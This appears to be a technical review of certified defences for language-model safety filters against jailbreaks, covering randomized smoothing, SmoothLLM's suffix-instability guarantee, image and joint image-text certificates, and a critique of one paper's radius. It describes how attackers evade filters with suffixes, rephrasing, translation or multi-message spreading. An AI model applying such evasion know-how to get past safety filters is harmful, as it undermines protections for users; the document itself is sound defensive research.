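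Suppose the vocabulary has only three words. The noise keeps each word with probability 0.6 and replaces it with each of the other two with probability 0.2. The detector flags 90% of the noisy copies of a prompt, and the attacker changes "weapon" to "recipe" in that prompt. The noise on the other words is the same for both prompts, so only the changed position matters.

| Word in the noisy copy | Probability, original | Probability, changed | Ratio | Flagged in the worst case | Flagged share after the change |
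|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| weapon | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/3 | all | 0.2 |
| garden | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | all | 0.2 |
| recipe | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | half | 0.3 |

The first two rows use up 0.8 of the 0.9, and half of the third row supplies the rest. The detector therefore still flags at least 70% of the copies after the change. With two changed words, the same calculation gives only 46%, so the certified radius under a majority vote is one word.

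For d changes, the ratio depends only on how many of the changed positions contain the attacker's word and how many contain the original. It has only 2d + 1 possible values, so a program can add up the probability of the texts that share each value without listing every text. If the detector returns a probability, the bound can be computed as a fractional knapsack problem, which allows part of an item to be packed. A detector that returns only yes or no gives a 0-1 knapsack problem, whose bound is at least as good but can take exponentially long to compute. Chen and colleagues use the fractional version for all their reported radii.

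### Two tokens, at a very low threshold

Chen and colleagues made detectors from four language models released in 2023 and 2024 by instructing them to classify requests. They certified 50 harmful requests from a public benchmark, using a million noisy copies of each and a 1% failure probability per request. The noise changed each token, or each character, with probability 0.1. The table gives the average certified number of substitutions, which can be anywhere in the prompt.

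| Detector | Random characters | Random tokens | Masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.84 | 2.02 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.16 | 1.54 | 1.82 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.24 | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.25 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Estimated limit from meaning | 4.04 | 2.12 | 2.12 |

For the last row, Chen and colleagues estimated the smallest number of tokens, K, whose removal would make each request harmless. A correct detector should change its answer once those tokens are removed, so its radius shouldn't exceed K − 1. GPT-4o's 2.02 is close to this limit.

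The smoothed detector calls a prompt harmful if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies (about one in 22,000) are flagged as harmful, rather than requiring a majority. Raising this threshold to 10% reduced the average radius to zero in the configurations that Chen and colleagues checked, because at β = 0.1 the noise hides a changed token in only 10% of copies. The masking bound therefore can't guarantee that more than 10% of copies will be flagged after even one change.

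A low threshold makes sense for a filter, where missing an attack may be worse than a false alarm, but it can require many runs. If an attacker pushes the flagged share down to just above the threshold, the filter needs about 100,000 runs to have a 99% chance of flagging even one copy. The threshold also has to be high enough to let harmless prompts through. Chen and colleagues set it using benign prompts from another benchmark, but this doesn't give an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate.

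#### Changes after the first ten tokens

In a second test, the attacker may change only what follows the first ten tokens. Chen and colleagues keep those ten noise-free, add 20 copies of a padding string to the end, and apply noise with β = 0.25 to the rest of the prompt and the padding. The Llama-3-8B detector then has an average radius of 6.41 tokens with random replacement and 6.57 with masking. These radii measure substitutions within the noisy region, not the length of a suffix an attacker could add.

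They are almost as high as the settings allow. With a million copies, even a unanimous vote certifies at most seven changes at β = 0.25 and 14 at β = 0.5, where masking averaged 12.35. The detector evidently flags nearly every noisy copy, probably because the ten protected tokens already contain most of a short harmful request. At β = 1, the noise destroys everything after those tokens and the radius becomes infinite. Chen and colleagues warn that this can be misleading, because a short suffix may change what the prompt asks for.

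The same cap of seven changes applies to longer prompts. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times and applied noise to the whole prompt, the estimated limit set by meaning rose to 14.60 tokens, but masking at β = 0.25 certified an average of only 6.84. They attribute most of the gap to noise that affects important words as often as unimportant ones, though the cap would have kept the average down anyway.

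### SmoothLLM and the fragile suffix

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), an earlier defence with a different kind of guarantee, is designed to stop attackers who add a suffix to a harmful request. It makes N copies of the whole prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and runs the language model on all of them. A judge then checks the answers, and SmoothLLM returns one that agrees with the majority verdict.

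The guarantee assumes that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that it stops working exactly when k or more of its characters change. If the prompt has m characters, the suffix has m_S, and the system changes M characters per copy, then the probability that one copy resists the attack is

s = Σ C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M), summed over i from k upwards.

This is the chance that at least k of the changes land in the suffix, ignoring the rare case in which a random replacement matches the original character. The defence succeeds if at least half of the N copies resist the attack. With a 240-character prompt, a 100-character suffix and 24 changes per copy, a 6-unstable suffix fails on 97.8% of copies. A vote over ten copies then fails less than once in ten million times.

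That number applies to one suffix whose fragility is known. It is not a radius, and a different suffix could still survive the changes. Someone defending a live system can't know k for an attack nobody has seen.

The assumption also fails in tests. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how often attacks on two 7-billion-parameter models still worked after k characters of the suffix had changed. The success rate fell exponentially but levelled off above zero. For one attack on Llama 2, with random character swaps, it was about

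0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

Attacks that depended on the meaning of the prompt survived character changes better than attacks that depended on an exact string.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore allow a suffix to succeed on a share ε of the copies in which at least k of its characters have changed. With ε = 5%, the fitted curve gives k = 6. In the example above, a single copy then resists the attack with probability at least 92.9%, and a vote over ten copies resists it more than 99.99% of the time.

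The formula needs a bound ε that holds for each suffix, but ε is estimated from an average over many attack prompts. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every suffix works on 5% of its copies, or that one suffix in twenty works on all of them. In the second case, that suffix wins the vote however many copies the system makes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also note that the curve must be refitted for every combination of model and attack. The result is a useful forecast for familiar attacks, but not a worst-case guarantee.

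### Models that read images

For a model that takes an image and a prompt, Seferis and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and add Gaussian noise to the image, so the ordinary ℓ2 theorem applies. They tested LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, on harmful prompts paired with an image, at σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter language model, was the judge.

With 100 noisy copies, the average certified radius was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 copies and half of that with 10,000. Certified accuracy was about 15% lower than with 10,000 copies. On four A100 processors, certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000. Certifying in three seconds is a real advance for models this slow, even though the radius is half of what 10,000 copies give. For one of the prompts shown in detail, no number of copies helped, because the model mostly gave harmful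 answers even without an attack.

The radii are also small for this kind of threat. At these settings no radius can exceed 1.60, which on a 224-by-224 image guarantees safety against changing every pixel value by about one level out of 255. The guarantee does not cover changes to the prompt.

### Changing the image and the text together

Some inputs are harmful only in combination, such as an innocent photograph and an innocent caption that together make a hateful joke. Delattre and colleagues certify a safety filter against an attacker who changes both. Separate certificates for the image and the text don't guarantee this protection, because each assumes that the other part stays fixed. Both changes can reduce the lead of the filter's decision over the alternative, so together they can overturn a decision that neither could overturn alone.

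Their theorem multiplies the two likelihood ratios and sorts by the product. With masking for the text, the result has a simple form. If β^d is the chance that the noise hides all d changed tokens, and the image moves by r, the flagged share stays at or above

β^d · Φ( Φ⁻¹(p′) − r/σ ), where p′ = (p_A − 1 + β^d) / β^d.

When the winning answer gets 99% of the votes in a majority vote with β = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the certificates cover changes to six tokens if only the text is attacked, or an image radius of 1.16 if only the image is attacked. If the attacker also changes three tokens, the certified image radius falls to 0.86, and with six changed tokens it falls to 0.26.

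The experiments used LLaVA-Guard, a model that classifies image-text pairs as safe or unsafe, with a denoiser for the images and random token replacement for the text. Delattre and colleagues built a set of 400 memes that the model flagged only when given both the image and the text. For changes to a text suffix, the joint certificate averaged 3.07 tokens, and its average image radius was 3.76 with one token changed. These guarantees were only slightly lower than those of the separate certificates, which averaged 3.26 tokens and a radius of 3.99. For changes anywhere in the text, the average fell from 1.02 tokens with the separate certificate to 0.33 with the joint one.

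These averages cover only the 100 memes for which a text or joint certificate was possible. Counting the other 300 as zero would reduce the joint averages for suffixes to about 0.8 tokens for the text and 0.9 for the image. The filter uses the same 0.0046% threshold as Chen and colleagues. At σ = 1, a pair flagged on half of its noisy copies gets an image radius of 3.91 under this threshold and none under a majority vote, so the radii aren't comparable with those for image classifiers. Certifying one input with 10,000 noisy copies took about 500 seconds on an H100 processor.

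### Training a model to read damaged prompts

The detectors above were not trained on noisy text. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune Llama-3-8B to recognize harmful requests from a random subset of their tokens. The system prompt and formatting always stay visible. The method blocks attention to the hidden tokens in the user's text instead of deleting them, so the visible tokens keep their positions. The training examples hide varying amounts of text, and at test time a vote over the model's outputs decides whether to refuse.

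With 70% of the tokens visible, Cheng and colleagues report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens and a drop in one attack's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%. The certified radius can't be right. Let ρ be the probability that all the changed tokens are hidden. The theorem requires the winning class to lead by more than 1 − 2ρ, but its proof gives 2 − 2ρ, because the winning class can lose a share of 1 − ρ and the other class can gain as much. No lead exceeds 1, so ρ has to be above one half. With 70% of the tokens visible, a single changed token is hidden only 30% of the time, so the method can't certify a decision against even one changed token.

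With the 100,000 votes that Cheng and colleagues used, even the incorrect condition allows at most seven tokens, half the number they report. The correct condition allows one token when 30% of tokens are visible and six when 10% are. At those levels, the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, drops from 67.9% to 56.1% and 34.2%, respectively. The fall in attack success doesn't depend on the theorem and may well be real. Training on damaged prompts should help any masking certificate by raising p_A, but it doesn't change how often the noise hides the attacker's words.

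### What a few certified tokens are worth

An attacker isn't limited to two substitutions, and can change nearly every token by rephrasing a request, translating it or spreading it over several messages. Chen and colleagues state that their certificates don't even cover insertions and deletions. More computation won't fix this for short requests, because a few substitutions can change their meaning, which limits the radius to less than the mathematics would allow.

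The bound is still worth computing because tests of randomized filters are hard to interpret. Random noise can make successful prompts harder to find without removing them, so a failed attack may only show that the search was weak. Chen and colleagues point out that a long suffix can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, and a filter that appears to withstand most such suffixes has probably not been tested against the right ones. A certified radius of two tokens doesn't depend on a search. If tests suggest that the same filter withstands 20 changed tokens, the evidence supports only a figure between two and 20.

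That makes the certificate more useful for evaluating a filter than for running one, since a million runs are feasible on each of 50 prompts but not on every message a chat service receives. The proxy certificate of Zargarbashi and colleagues would reduce the computation, but its guarantee holds only on average, which is unsuitable when users choose prompts to defeat it. Certificates of this size are most useful where the attacker controls only a few tokens, such as one short field in a fixed template.
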